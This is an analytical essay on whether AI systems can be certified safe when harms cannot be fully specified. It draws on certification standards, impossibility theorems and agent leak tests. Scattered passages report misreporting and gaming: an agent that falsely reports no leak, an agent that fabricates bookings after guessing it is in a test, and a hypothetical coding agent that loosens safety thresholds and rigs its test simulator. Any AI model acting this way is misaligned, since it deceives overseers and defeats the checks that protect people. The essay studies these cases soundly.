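# Can an AI system be certified safe if its unsafe behaviours cannot all be specified in advance?

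## What it means to certify a system safe, and the argument from the missing list of harms

In safety certification, an independent body examines a product and states in writing that it meets certain requirements. Aircraft parts and medical devices go through this process, and people who can't check them themselves rely on the result. Governments, companies and researchers now ask whether AI systems can be certified too. They mainly mean language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and that people use for almost anything) and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email and databases. Nobody has listed everything such a system might do wrong, and some writers conclude from this that nobody can certify one as safe. Others answer that testers can look for dangerous behaviour without a list, or that a body can certify a system for one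 limited use.

### The vocabulary of certification

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, which someone can use to check the system. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for certification vocabulary, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and allows requirements to be detailed or general.

Engineers then check two things. At NASA, verification means showing that a product meets each "shall" statement among its requirements, and validation means showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual shorthand, "did we build the system right" for verification and "did we build the right system?" for validation. The paper gives the example of a model built to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, which used each patient's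 past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model like that could predict costs perfectly and pass verification, but fail validation because it would still underestimate those patients' needs.

Electropedia (2013) defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. In software, a hazard can be thought of as a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as an agent's standing access to payroll files it never needs.

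A certificate is written assurance from an independent body that a product "meets specific requirements", according to *Conformity assessment*, a public guide from the standards organisation ISO. The IEC, ISO's sister body for electrical standards, notes that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. In practice, the certifying body judges that a named system meets a named standard for a named use.

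"Safe" is harder to define than any of these. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records that the researchers present had no single concise definition. Their meanings ranged from a drone not hitting the ceiling, to miles driven without an accident, to "avoiding harm". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". It includes "unacceptable" because people can rarely avoid harm completely, and "use" because the same software may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli) argues that people who work on AI have broadened the word well beyond its meaning in safety science, to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. A list of harms has to be longer to cover this broader meaning.

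### Manheim's rod and his argument

David Manheim (2023) uses a metal rod to explain the engineering view in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rod is rated to hold up to a certain weight, for a certain time, within a certain temperature range. To use invented figures, the specification might be 500 kilograms for a day between −20 and 40 °C. A laboratory verifies this by hanging 500 kilograms from the rod in a cold chamber and then in a warm one, and measuring how far it bends, because the hazard is that the rod bends until it drops its load. Someone who wants the rod for a hoist still has to validate the choice, because a hoist jerks its load, while the laboratory's weight hung still. The same rod can pass for one temperature range and fail for another, so it can only be judged "acceptable for this application".

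His complaint is that people outside AI safety research talk about language models as if something similar had happened to them. The argument runs:

1. To check whether a system is safe is to check it against a statement, explicit or at least implicit, of what would count as failure.
2. Language models have no such statement. Nobody has set out what they must and must not do or where people may use them, and researchers keep finding whole new classes of failure.
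3. So a claim that a language model is safe has no content, and verifying its safety is "meaningless".

The second premise is factual. Manheim accepts that safety audits and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) cover many known kinds of failure, but says that testers have no predetermined standard for what they must check. Habli reached a similar view from safety engineering. He describes a gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification its developers build to, and says that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid naming a purpose.

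The premise that unsafe behaviours cannot all be specified in advance is weaker for a single task, because people can write down at least part of what failure means for it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea of agents doing twelve ordinary office jobs, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. For each job, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. Where they could, they replaced vague criteria with factual ones. For example, they would ask whether any email disclosed an API key (a string of characters that gives software access to a service) rather than "sensitive information".

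Manheim also concludes that if a company releases a model without saying what people can safely use it for, without verification against a relevant standard and without a clear instruction not to use it elsewhere, it is "an unsafe model". This does not follow from the three steps and is hard to reconcile with them, because if "safe" has no meaning without a standard, neither does "unsafe". The conclusion makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof. A builder sensibly treats an unrated rod as unfit to carry a load until someone tests it, whatever its actual strength.

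### Objections and replies

Readers of the post disputed the first premise. One used the rod example to argue that a car whose rod meets the safety standard would be exactly as safe if nobody had ever written the standard, though using the rod without a standard would still be dumb. Besides, a rod that meets a standard is only safe if the standard is reasonable, and people eventually rely on an informal notion of safety to judge that. Manheim replied that his key point was about people's claims and their confidence, and conceded that he had communicated it less well than he had hoped.

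Another commenter later made the same point by noting that standards are meant to produce systems that are safe in the ordinary sense. The commenter asked how anyone could discuss whether a standard is good enough if it is incoherent to say that a system unsafe in that sense might pass it. This looks like the most damaging objection to the argument as first written. It starts from the informal idea of harm and judges the standard by it, whereas the post had started from the standard.

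The grizzly bear was a similar example. No explicit standard exists for whether a grizzly is safe, but people can discuss the question sensibly using guidelines for encounters and knowledge of how grizzlies tend to act. Manheim answered that a written standard was never the fundamental issue. Someone who can say that a thing will reliably cause serious harm to people who come near it already has a clear understanding of how it would be unsafe and a way to check. He objected to calling a system safe without any idea of what unsafe would be, which he considered as meaningless as calling it "qwrgz".

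The commenter argued that things can be safe or unsafe without our knowing it. Manheim agreed and offered a new title, to the effect that if nobody can reasonably describe a system as unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way either. The commenter preferred this but noted that people do share some criteria. Almost everyone would call a system unsafe, without further specification, if it killed 99% of life on earth over ten years. Manheim counted this too as an informal but concrete way for a system to be unsafe.

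One commenter argued from practice that people recognise some harms when they see them and can deliberately try to set them off. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tried and failed to get dangerous behaviour out of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The commenter took this as some evidence that such behaviour is hard to produce, and thought that, for AI, trying to provoke failures might work better than writing a clean logical description of them. Manheim replied that people who can recognise some kinds of harm do have an idea of what would be unsafe. A vague description, he said, "allows for a vague idea of safety", and he would prefer that to the usual attitude, which he summed up as not having been convinced that the system will fail and hurt anyone.

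One reader argued that standards for AI are both impossible and unnecessary, since other branches of engineering have had standards and drifted into failure anyway. Manheim replied that this shows standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. The same reader objected that the post had called red-teaming meaningless. Manheim denied this and said he thought such testing was a great idea. But the post does say that "exploration or verification" of a model's safety is meaningless without a standard, which is hard to read any other way, so he had changed his position, or at least his wording.

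The replies leave a narrower point, which I think is much harder to dispute. A claim of safety has exactly as much content as the speaker's idea of what would count as unsafe.

 

The narrower version still counts against much public talk about safety. A commenter cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-4 the company's safest model yet, and called such statements close to meaningless. The narrower version does not count against a hospital's claim that an agent will not email patients' diagnoses to strangers. It also does not require a complete specification of harm, one that correctly classifies every possible behaviour as harmful or not, because a single loosely described harm is enough to give the word "safe" some meaning.

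### Three readings of "cannot be certified"

Someone who says that nobody can certify an AI system as safe may mean that the claim of safety is meaningless. Experiments on the model can't settle whether it is; one has to ask what the speaker would accept as showing the claim false. If the answer is "an email with a diagnosis in it", the claim has meaning, however much it leaves out.

The speaker may mean instead that nobody can prove the system safe. The relevant evidence is then theorems about what any method of checking can decide and, on the other side, proofs about actual systems. A missing list of harms directly undermines an attempt at proof, because a proof needs an exact statement to prove. More testing will not solve this problem. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the possible inputs and outputs of capable AI systems are effectively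 unbounded, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system.

Or the speaker may mean that nobody can justify confidence in the system's safety. Whether that is true is an empirical question, which depends on how often approved systems went on to cause harm, how often the accident that happened was missing from the list of hazards, and how reliably testers find flaws that are known to be there. Most safety engineering is concerned with justified confidence. Freedom from unacceptable risk "is rarely, if ever, a certainty", Habli writes, and engineers express it with a degree of confidence. Navaie, having given up on comprehensive assurance, makes a comparison with clinical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though they cannot cover every kind of patient. Claims of this kind have conditions attached. *A Structured Approach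 to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as a model the claim that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments".

If the claim of safety were meaningless, the other two questions would not arise, since nobody can prove or trust a sentence without content. But confidence in a claim can be justified without proof. Doctors, for example, often have good reason to prescribe drugs that nobody has proved harmless. So if the argument from the missing list shows only that there is no proof of safety, it needs a further step, and some evidence for that step, to show that confidence is unjustified.

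### Ten thousand clean tests

The Chinese word "anquan" covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separating the two, and it puts the reviewer's question well: which claim is someone making, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence? Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 tests on an agent that answers requests about confidential records, and finds no leak. People draw at least four claims from this kind of result, and the claims differ greatly in strength.

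The weakest claim is that nobody saw a failure. It covers only those 10,000 runs and what the observers noticed in them, and even then it can mislead. In one run that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent had to summarise a set of software issues while leaving out sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The language model grading the run marked it safe. A human reviewer said the run had tested nothing, because the agent never opened the sensitive material. In another run, an agent gave a customer the company's internal risk flags about that customer, then reported that it had revealed none. A hospital that relied on its agent's own reports would have recorded no failure in such a run.

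A second claim is that the agent passed the test. The hospital needs a rule for what counts as passing, fixed before the test, and an independent body could certify the result. Passing shows only that the agent met that rule. If the rule is that no email may contain an API key, an agent that emails a diagnosis to the wrong person passes.

People usually want the third claim, that the agent will not leak records in use. This is a prediction, and it holds only if the tests resemble the use closely enough. The two institutes' results show that safe behaviour in one set of tests may not carry over even to similar work. When Singapore's institute ran the six scenarios it had designed, one agent, which Baek and colleagues call Model B, met all 290 safety criteria over 60 runs. The Korean institute built the same scenarios independently and found Model B fully safe in 59 of 60 runs, so the first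 result was not due to one laboratory's software. But when Singapore ran the six scenarios that Korea had designed, which also involved routine work with confidential data, Model B was fully safe in only 33 of 55 runs. Agents can also notice that they are in a test, though this was rare. When a flight-booking site would not open, one agent reasoned that it was in a demo environment and made up the reservation details.

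The strongest claim is that the agent cannot leak records, and no number of clean test runs supports it. In the opinion piece *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, Somani (2026) remarks that tests only show what happened, not which failures are impossible, even if going from 1,000 test cases to 10,000 looks like progress. To support the claim, the hospital would need a proof or a design that removes the agent's means of leaking records, such as giving it no connection to anything outside the records office. Even then, someone has to define a leak. A proof that no API key can leave the building by email covers only API keys and email, so it would not rule out a nurse reading a diagnosis off the wrong screen.

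## Is a complete specification of harm impossible, and does certification need one?

Even a leak of hospital records is hard to define, and leaks are only one kind of harm. Probably nobody can specify every kind of harm a general-purpose system could cause, although the best-known mathematical argument for this fails. The conclusion that such a system therefore cannot be certified is much weaker, because a specification can leave out most of what there is to know about harm and still keep a system safe.

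### Young's inequality

In January 2025 Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used information theory to argue that any specification of harm must be incomplete. Young examined four increasingly sophisticated levels of specification and concluded that each leaves a gap. A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), restates the argument. Young asks how anyone can expect to encode harm for an AI system in an open world when medicine has not fully specified it "after millennia of effort".

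The formal claim is that I(O;I) < H(O), where O is whether something is harmful and the second I is the specification's verdict on a case. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before consulting the specification. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" a quarter of the time has about 0.8. The mutual information I(O;I) is the number of bits by which the verdict reduces that uncertainty. The inequality therefore means that some uncertainty about harm always remains. Young's example was triage, in which medical staff decide whom to treat first. If disagreement about harm in triage amounts to 0.8 bits and the specification provides 0.4, half of the information is missing.

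Young derives the inequality from the premise that harm is external to the specification and from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal from a source can't add information about that source. If a company learns about harm only from the people who label its data, its specification can't contain more information about harm than their labels do. But it can contain just as much, because the theorem gives only "less than or equal to". I(O;I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains after the verdict. The two are equal if none remains, so to assert the strict inequality is to assert that the specification is incomplete, which is what Young set out to prove.

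The fact that harm is external to a specification doesn't prove that the specification must miss some of it. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note and H(O) is 1 bit, but the note records that bit in full. The later paper adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero, which Young treats as a sign that the concept is ambiguous or depends on context. The coin also meets this condition, though its result is unambiguous. H(O) is above zero whenever some cases are harmful and others are not, even if the line between them is sharp.

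Young could repair the proof by assuming that harm remains uncertain even to someone who knows everything a specification could draw on. The strict inequality would then follow, but only because it is already part of the assumption. Evidence for that assumption has to come from studying harm. Young has since replaced the January paper with *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025), which addresses a different problem.

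### Disagreement, context and new kinds of harm

People disagree about harm, even within one profession. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and the same eight scales. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm and least about answers on ADHD. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture.

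These were grades on a scale, and psychiatrists who grade an answer differently may still agree that the worst answers are harmful. A specification could cover the answers they agree on, but for the rest it would have to favour some psychiatrists' judgments over others'. Specifying harm is also harder because, as Jafari and colleagues point out, the same answer may help one user and harm another, depending on things about them that a reader of the transcript can't see.

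New kinds of harm also appear, and AI systems may create some of them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) imagines an assistant trained to get people's consent before it does anything important. As the assistant becomes a large part of its users' lives, they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. It still gets explicit approval every time, but the approval no longer shows that people are choosing freely. Spizzirri argues that retraining the assistant on newer preferences would not solve this, because the new version would be just as exposed to the next change in what consent means.

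This is a good objection to a permanent specification, but a certificate can expire. If such meanings change over years, a body that reviews its standard every few months might keep up. Frequent review would not work for changes that reviewers can't detect. Spizzirri gives the example of a model whose explanations of its reasoning are clear and convincing but don't match how it reached its answers. The people who rate those explanations for transparency can't reliably detect the mismatch.

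Companies write specifications anyway. OpenAI publishes a long one, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested it with requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral. Three language models judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the document. The judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of a random sample of these requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another. Zhang and colleagues took such cases as a sign of problems in the document itself, and when they read them, they found principles that contradicted each other. The judges also often disagreed with one another, largely because they interpreted the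 wording differently. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that a long and careful document leaves many cases open.

Ethical theory raises another obstacle. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, cites theorems by ethicists that seem to rule out a formal specification of values when people have several independent goals they can't reduce to one. Spizzirri argues similarly from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure. These arguments apply mainly to attempts to rank all outcomes on a single scale, whereas a specification of harm only needs to separate what is acceptable from what is not. Two people who can't agree whether liberty matters more than equality may still agree that an agent shouldn't email a diagnosis to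 a stranger.

### Yao's enumeration paradox

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that machine learning makes the missing list a logical problem as well as a practical one. The argument, which Yao calls the enumeration paradox, runs:

1. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for complex behaviour. If they could, they would write an ordinary program.
2. A safe system has to follow rules, such as "avoid harm", that nobody can spell out for every context.
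3. A model learns a rule by generalising from examples, so it needs a comprehensive set of examples that shows where the rule's boundaries lie.
4. To produce that set, people would already have to know how the rule applies in every context, which is the list they don't have.

Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and applies this to certification. Engineers who certify a bridge or a reactor begin by listing every credible way it can fail. Nobody can do this for an AI system in an open world, so its developers can't complete the first step of certification.

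The fourth step is the weak one, because people can often label an example correctly without being able to state the rule. They can label photographs of dogs without a list of what makes a dog look like a dog, and models still learn to recognise dogs from those labels. Jafari and colleagues trace the use of human feedback in AI to people's difficulty in writing down what they want from a system, even though they often know a good output when they see it. Requiring "comprehensive" examples is also too strong. If a model can generalise, as the third step supposes, its examples don't have to cover every context. The argument then shows only that examples can't guarantee perfect behaviour, which few safety engineers would dispute.

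Yao presents five groups of theorems as confirmation of the paradox, but the formal set-up begins with a function that assigns an amount of harm to every output. That function is already a complete specification, so most of the theorems are about how hard it is to find or check a safe system once someone has defined harm. Theorems about checking still matter, because some properties of programs are undecidable (no general procedure can determine whether a program has them), but they can't show that a complete definition of harm is impossible.

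The comparison with other engineering also overstates how complete other engineers' specifications are. They list only the failures they find credible, and in Yao's own description they specify how an aircraft must behave only under "all specified flight conditions". Failures that nobody had listed have caused accidents in those industries too.

Still, the reply to Yao depends on how good the judges are. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI counsellors, compares a language model's judgements of 100 of its conversations with those of two experts. The model flagged between 91.5% and 95.2% of the conversations that the experts called harmful. But agreement beyond chance was only fair, which suggests that the model also flagged many of the harmless ones. A regulator might accept this, since false alarms are less serious than missed harm.

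In another comparison, from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a language model missed, in 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), a high potential for harm that a clinician had seen. That figure understates how often the model missed serious cases, because most pairs involved no serious harm. The model gave its worst rating only 21.8% of the time, from which one can estimate that it missed at least a fifth of the cases clinicians considered serious.

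Developers also train models to satisfy such judges, which makes the judges less reliable. Spizzirri describes how a model in training can find outputs that score well with the judge but that nobody wanted. Its developers may have no example of that failure until somebody notices it.

### Listing, defining and recognising

The fact that nobody can list every harm does not show that harm is impossible to define. Nobody can list all the prime numbers, because there are infinitely many, but we can define them exactly as the whole numbers above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and themselves.

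*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out two kinds of definition of harm. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms her if it is a cause of harm. These accounts can give different answers. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a woman's file a minute before a failing disk would have destroyed it. The agent did not harm her on the counterfactual account, because she would have lost the file anyway, but it did on the causal account, because its decision caused the loss.

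Either definition covers endless cases, including ones nobody has thought of. Under the counterfactual account, even the assistant whose users trust it too much might count as harmful, if they would have been better off without its influence. But these definitions are much harder to apply than the definition of a prime. Anyone can check whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number above 1. To check for counterfactual harm, a certifier has to know what would otherwise have happened and what counts as being better off. The three psychiatrists could accept the same definition and still disagree about the same answers.

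People can also recognise harm without a list or a definition. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, an agent sent a customer the company's internal risk flags. A manager who saw this would object at once, even if no rule forbade it. Reviewers can find harms this way and then add rules against them.

But they can't recognise a harm that hasn't happened yet. Jafari and colleagues note that in mental health, consequences unfold over months and years, and a person rating an answer can't see them. A user who slowly comes to rely too much on a chatbot might never receive an answer that looks wrong.

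Other harms are too small to notice in any single conversation. If an assistant steers a million people towards insurance that costs each of them $2 too much, together they lose $2 million. An analyst could find this by looking at the conversations together, but only if they thought to compare prices. Reviewers may also have all the facts about a case and still disagree about whether it is harmful, as the psychiatrists did.

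### A thousand states, ten of them harmful

A certifier may still know enough to certify a system even if nobody can list or define every harm and reviewers miss some. For example, a system might be in any of 1,000 equally likely states, of which 10 are harmful. Nobody knows which 10, but everyone knows that they are all in a particular region of 100 states.

One state in 100 is harmful overall, so the uncertainty about whether a random state is harmful is 0.081 bits (−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99). If someone learns only whether the state is in the region, no uncertainty remains when it is outside. One state in 10 is harmful inside the region, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Only a tenth of the states are inside, so 0.047 bits remain on average, and the region flag carries about 0.034 of the 0.081 bits. By Young's measure, more than half of the information about harm is missing,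 even though a system that stays out of the region does no harm.

A more informative specification can be less safe. A rule that names 9 of the 10 harmful states exactly carries about 0.069 bits of information, twice as much as the region flag, but it still allows the tenth.

| Rule | Bits captured, of 0.081 | Harmless states it forbids | Harmful states it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid exactly the 10 harmful states | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
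| Forbid the region of 100 | 0.034 | 90 | 0 |
| Forbid 9 of the 10 harmful states | 0.069 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information measures how well a rule distinguishes harmful states from harmless ones. Safety requires only that the rule not classify a harmful state as harmless, while classifying a harmless state as harmful makes the system less useful. Forbidding the region is a conservative rule, meaning that it allows only safe behaviour but also excludes some safe behaviour, in this case 90 harmless states. Engineers use such rules in working systems and can do so without a complete specification of harm. Even if Young's inequality held for every specification, that would not show that certification is impossible.

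Young similarly proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that apply whatever its software does. A circuit breaker works this way, tripping on the current alone. Theorists don't always require perfection either. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a problem in which people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives, with a stated probability. A certifier could use such a standard, given good reasons for the allowed margin of disagreement and the probability.

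### Why the rest is hard to vouch for

The example assumes that no harmful state lies outside the forbidden region, but a real certifier has to establish this. If an eleventh harmful state is among the other 900, a system can reach it without breaking the rule. The certifier therefore needs good grounds for believing that none of those 900 states is harmful, but doesn't need to know which of the 100 forbidden states are harmful, or why.

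For a machine with one job, physics may provide those grounds. An engineer can work out that a slow, weak robot arm in a locked cage won't crush a passer-by, and can treat everything beyond the cage as out of its reach. For an agent that writes software or talks to the public, nobody has a comparable account of the effects it could have, and that account would have to cover more for a more capable agent.

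In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical failure at an electricity company. A highly capable coding agent has the goal of reducing power cuts while its code continues to pass simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can forbid both tricks once it has seen them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

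They also prove a lower bound on how much a designer would have to specify. The designer gives the agent a stand-in for what people want, and the agent pursues it as far as it can. For the result to stay above a safety threshold, the stand-in must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is a capable agent's highest average chance of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for. D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities, measures how much the safety threshold differs from roughly what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. When p is small, the bound is large because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many alternatives.

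The size of the bound depends on the figures. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues are thinking of far larger amounts, perhaps terabytes to specify a single outcome, with millions or billions of outcomes to specify. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones, and nobody has measured whether they are. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of information required to remain prohibitive.

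Their results are more encouraging about limited systems. In their model, an agent that acts at random is harmless because it lacks the competence to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a very short specification can make an agent more useful than a random one if something limits how hard the agent pursues its goal. This result concerns average performance, so it wouldn't justify a certificate by itself. But it suggests that how much a specification must contain depends on what the system can do, and that a certifier can ask for a less capable system instead of a longer specification.

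A certifier who can't limit the system might instead forbid more and more of what it does. Yao points out that if everyone affected may add whatever they consider harmful, the forbidden region can grow until it covers everything. For example, one psychiatrist might forbid a chatbot to discuss suicidal thoughts at any length, and another might forbid it to cut the conversation short. A robot arm can usually stop without doing harm, but Jafari and colleagues warn that a chatbot that stops answering a suicidal user may make things worse. The chatbot may therefore have no state that everyone accepts as safe.

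## Impossibility theorems about checking programs and models

Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of harm, a certifier would still have to find out whether a given system ever causes it. Several theorems limit what anyone can find out about programs using a method that must work for every possible program. A certifier usually has only one program to judge, yet some writers take these theorems as proof that nobody can certify an AI system as safe.

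### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no procedure can be right about every program.

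Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how the program is written. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a patient's record. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting them.

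*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper from 2016, applied the argument to AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) assumes the best case, in which people have written down, in a precise programming language, control strategies that would reliably prevent all harm. They still can't guarantee that they will contain the system. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, presents the argument in a simple setting. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The only rule is that a program must never open the safe. The argument then runs:

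1. Take any puzzle that a computer can attack by trying one candidate solution after another.
2. Write a program that does this and opens the safe if it finds a solution.
3. If the puzzle has a solution, the program eventually finds it and opens the safe. If it has none, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.
4. One such puzzle is to find the step at which some other program stops. A gatekeeper that was right about every program of this kind would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

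Pérez-Acle gives an example program, only a few lines long, that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computers have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. In a run of a million steps, it did not open the safe. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

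### What a finite record can confirm

Suppose a program is forbidden to open a safe. If it opens the safe at step 900, a record of those 900 steps proves that it broke the rule, and any other violation can be confirmed the same way. But no record of past steps proves that a program will never open the safe. Some programs are easy to certify, such as those with no instruction for opening it, but Pérez-Acle proves that no set of machine-checkable rules can certify every program that never opens the safe without also certifying one that does.

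Two other rules are even harder to check, because in general neither compliance nor a violation can be confirmed. Under a confidentiality rule, a program receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report whichever it gets. Suppose we run one copy of the program with each memo and compare the reports. Reports that match so far may differ later. If one report has an extra line, the copy writing the shorter report may have finished, which would be a leak, or may just be slow. Under a responsiveness rule, every customer must eventually get an answer. Even after a thousand customers have been answered, the next one may never be, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

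Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a fact about a program's visible behaviour only if some finite record establishes that fact regardless of what the program does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements about things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because an inspector can confirm them. But people mostly care about what the program does afterwards, and a program that has published its statement can still act unsafely.

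### Longer rulebooks and time limits

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. Call a rulebook sound if it never clears an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle proves that for every sound rulebook there is a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook doesn't clear, and shows how to write one. The program searches for evidence that would clear it under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would clear an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook never does. So the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, which means the program is safe but the rulebook doesn't clear it. Adding a rule for this program produces a new rulebook, which fails to clear another safe program. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

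If the rulebook is sound, anyone who has followed this argument knows that the missed program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same fact in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. Their checker tests whether programs always stop, and may output "don't know". They write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the output is "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. A checker that makes no false claims can't output "always stops" here, so the program stops. A person who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, though the checker can't. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI system that makes no false claims, and that people trust to make none, can't match humans at every task. But the example also means that a certifier can sometimes clear a program that the certifier's own software can't.

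A time limit makes the question decidable. If a hospital stops every program after an hour, it can check whether a program would open the safe by running it for an hour in a sandbox, where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Given a faster checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. In a simulation with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran each program for the full limit was right about the program written against it. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

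Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state they might reach. But even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quick checker therefore has to make mistakes or decline to judge some programs. A conservative rule, for example, excludes some safe programs.

### How often random programs cause trouble

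These proofs use programs designed to defeat a checker. To see how often other programs defeat one, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

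For confidentiality, lengthening the test beyond 64 steps did not help. It still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs that tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps had wrongly rejected. Every one published the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had always published more of it when the test ended.

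Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". That is fair for these programs, but the error rates exclude any program whose true status the analysis couldn't settle, and those are likely to be the difficult cases. Random programs also differ from useful ones. Most of the unsafe random programs broke the rule within their first six steps, whereas people often want software to do something much later, such as renewing a subscription after a year. A short test would provide little evidence about such delayed behaviour.

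### Agarwal's trilemma

Most AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters that training adjusts. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method of checking them can have all three of the following properties:

- soundness, meaning that it never passes an unsafe system;
- completeness, meaning that it never rejects a safe one (a complete specification of harm is something else);
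- tractability, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Any two are possible together. A checker that passes everything is complete and fast, for example, but not sound.

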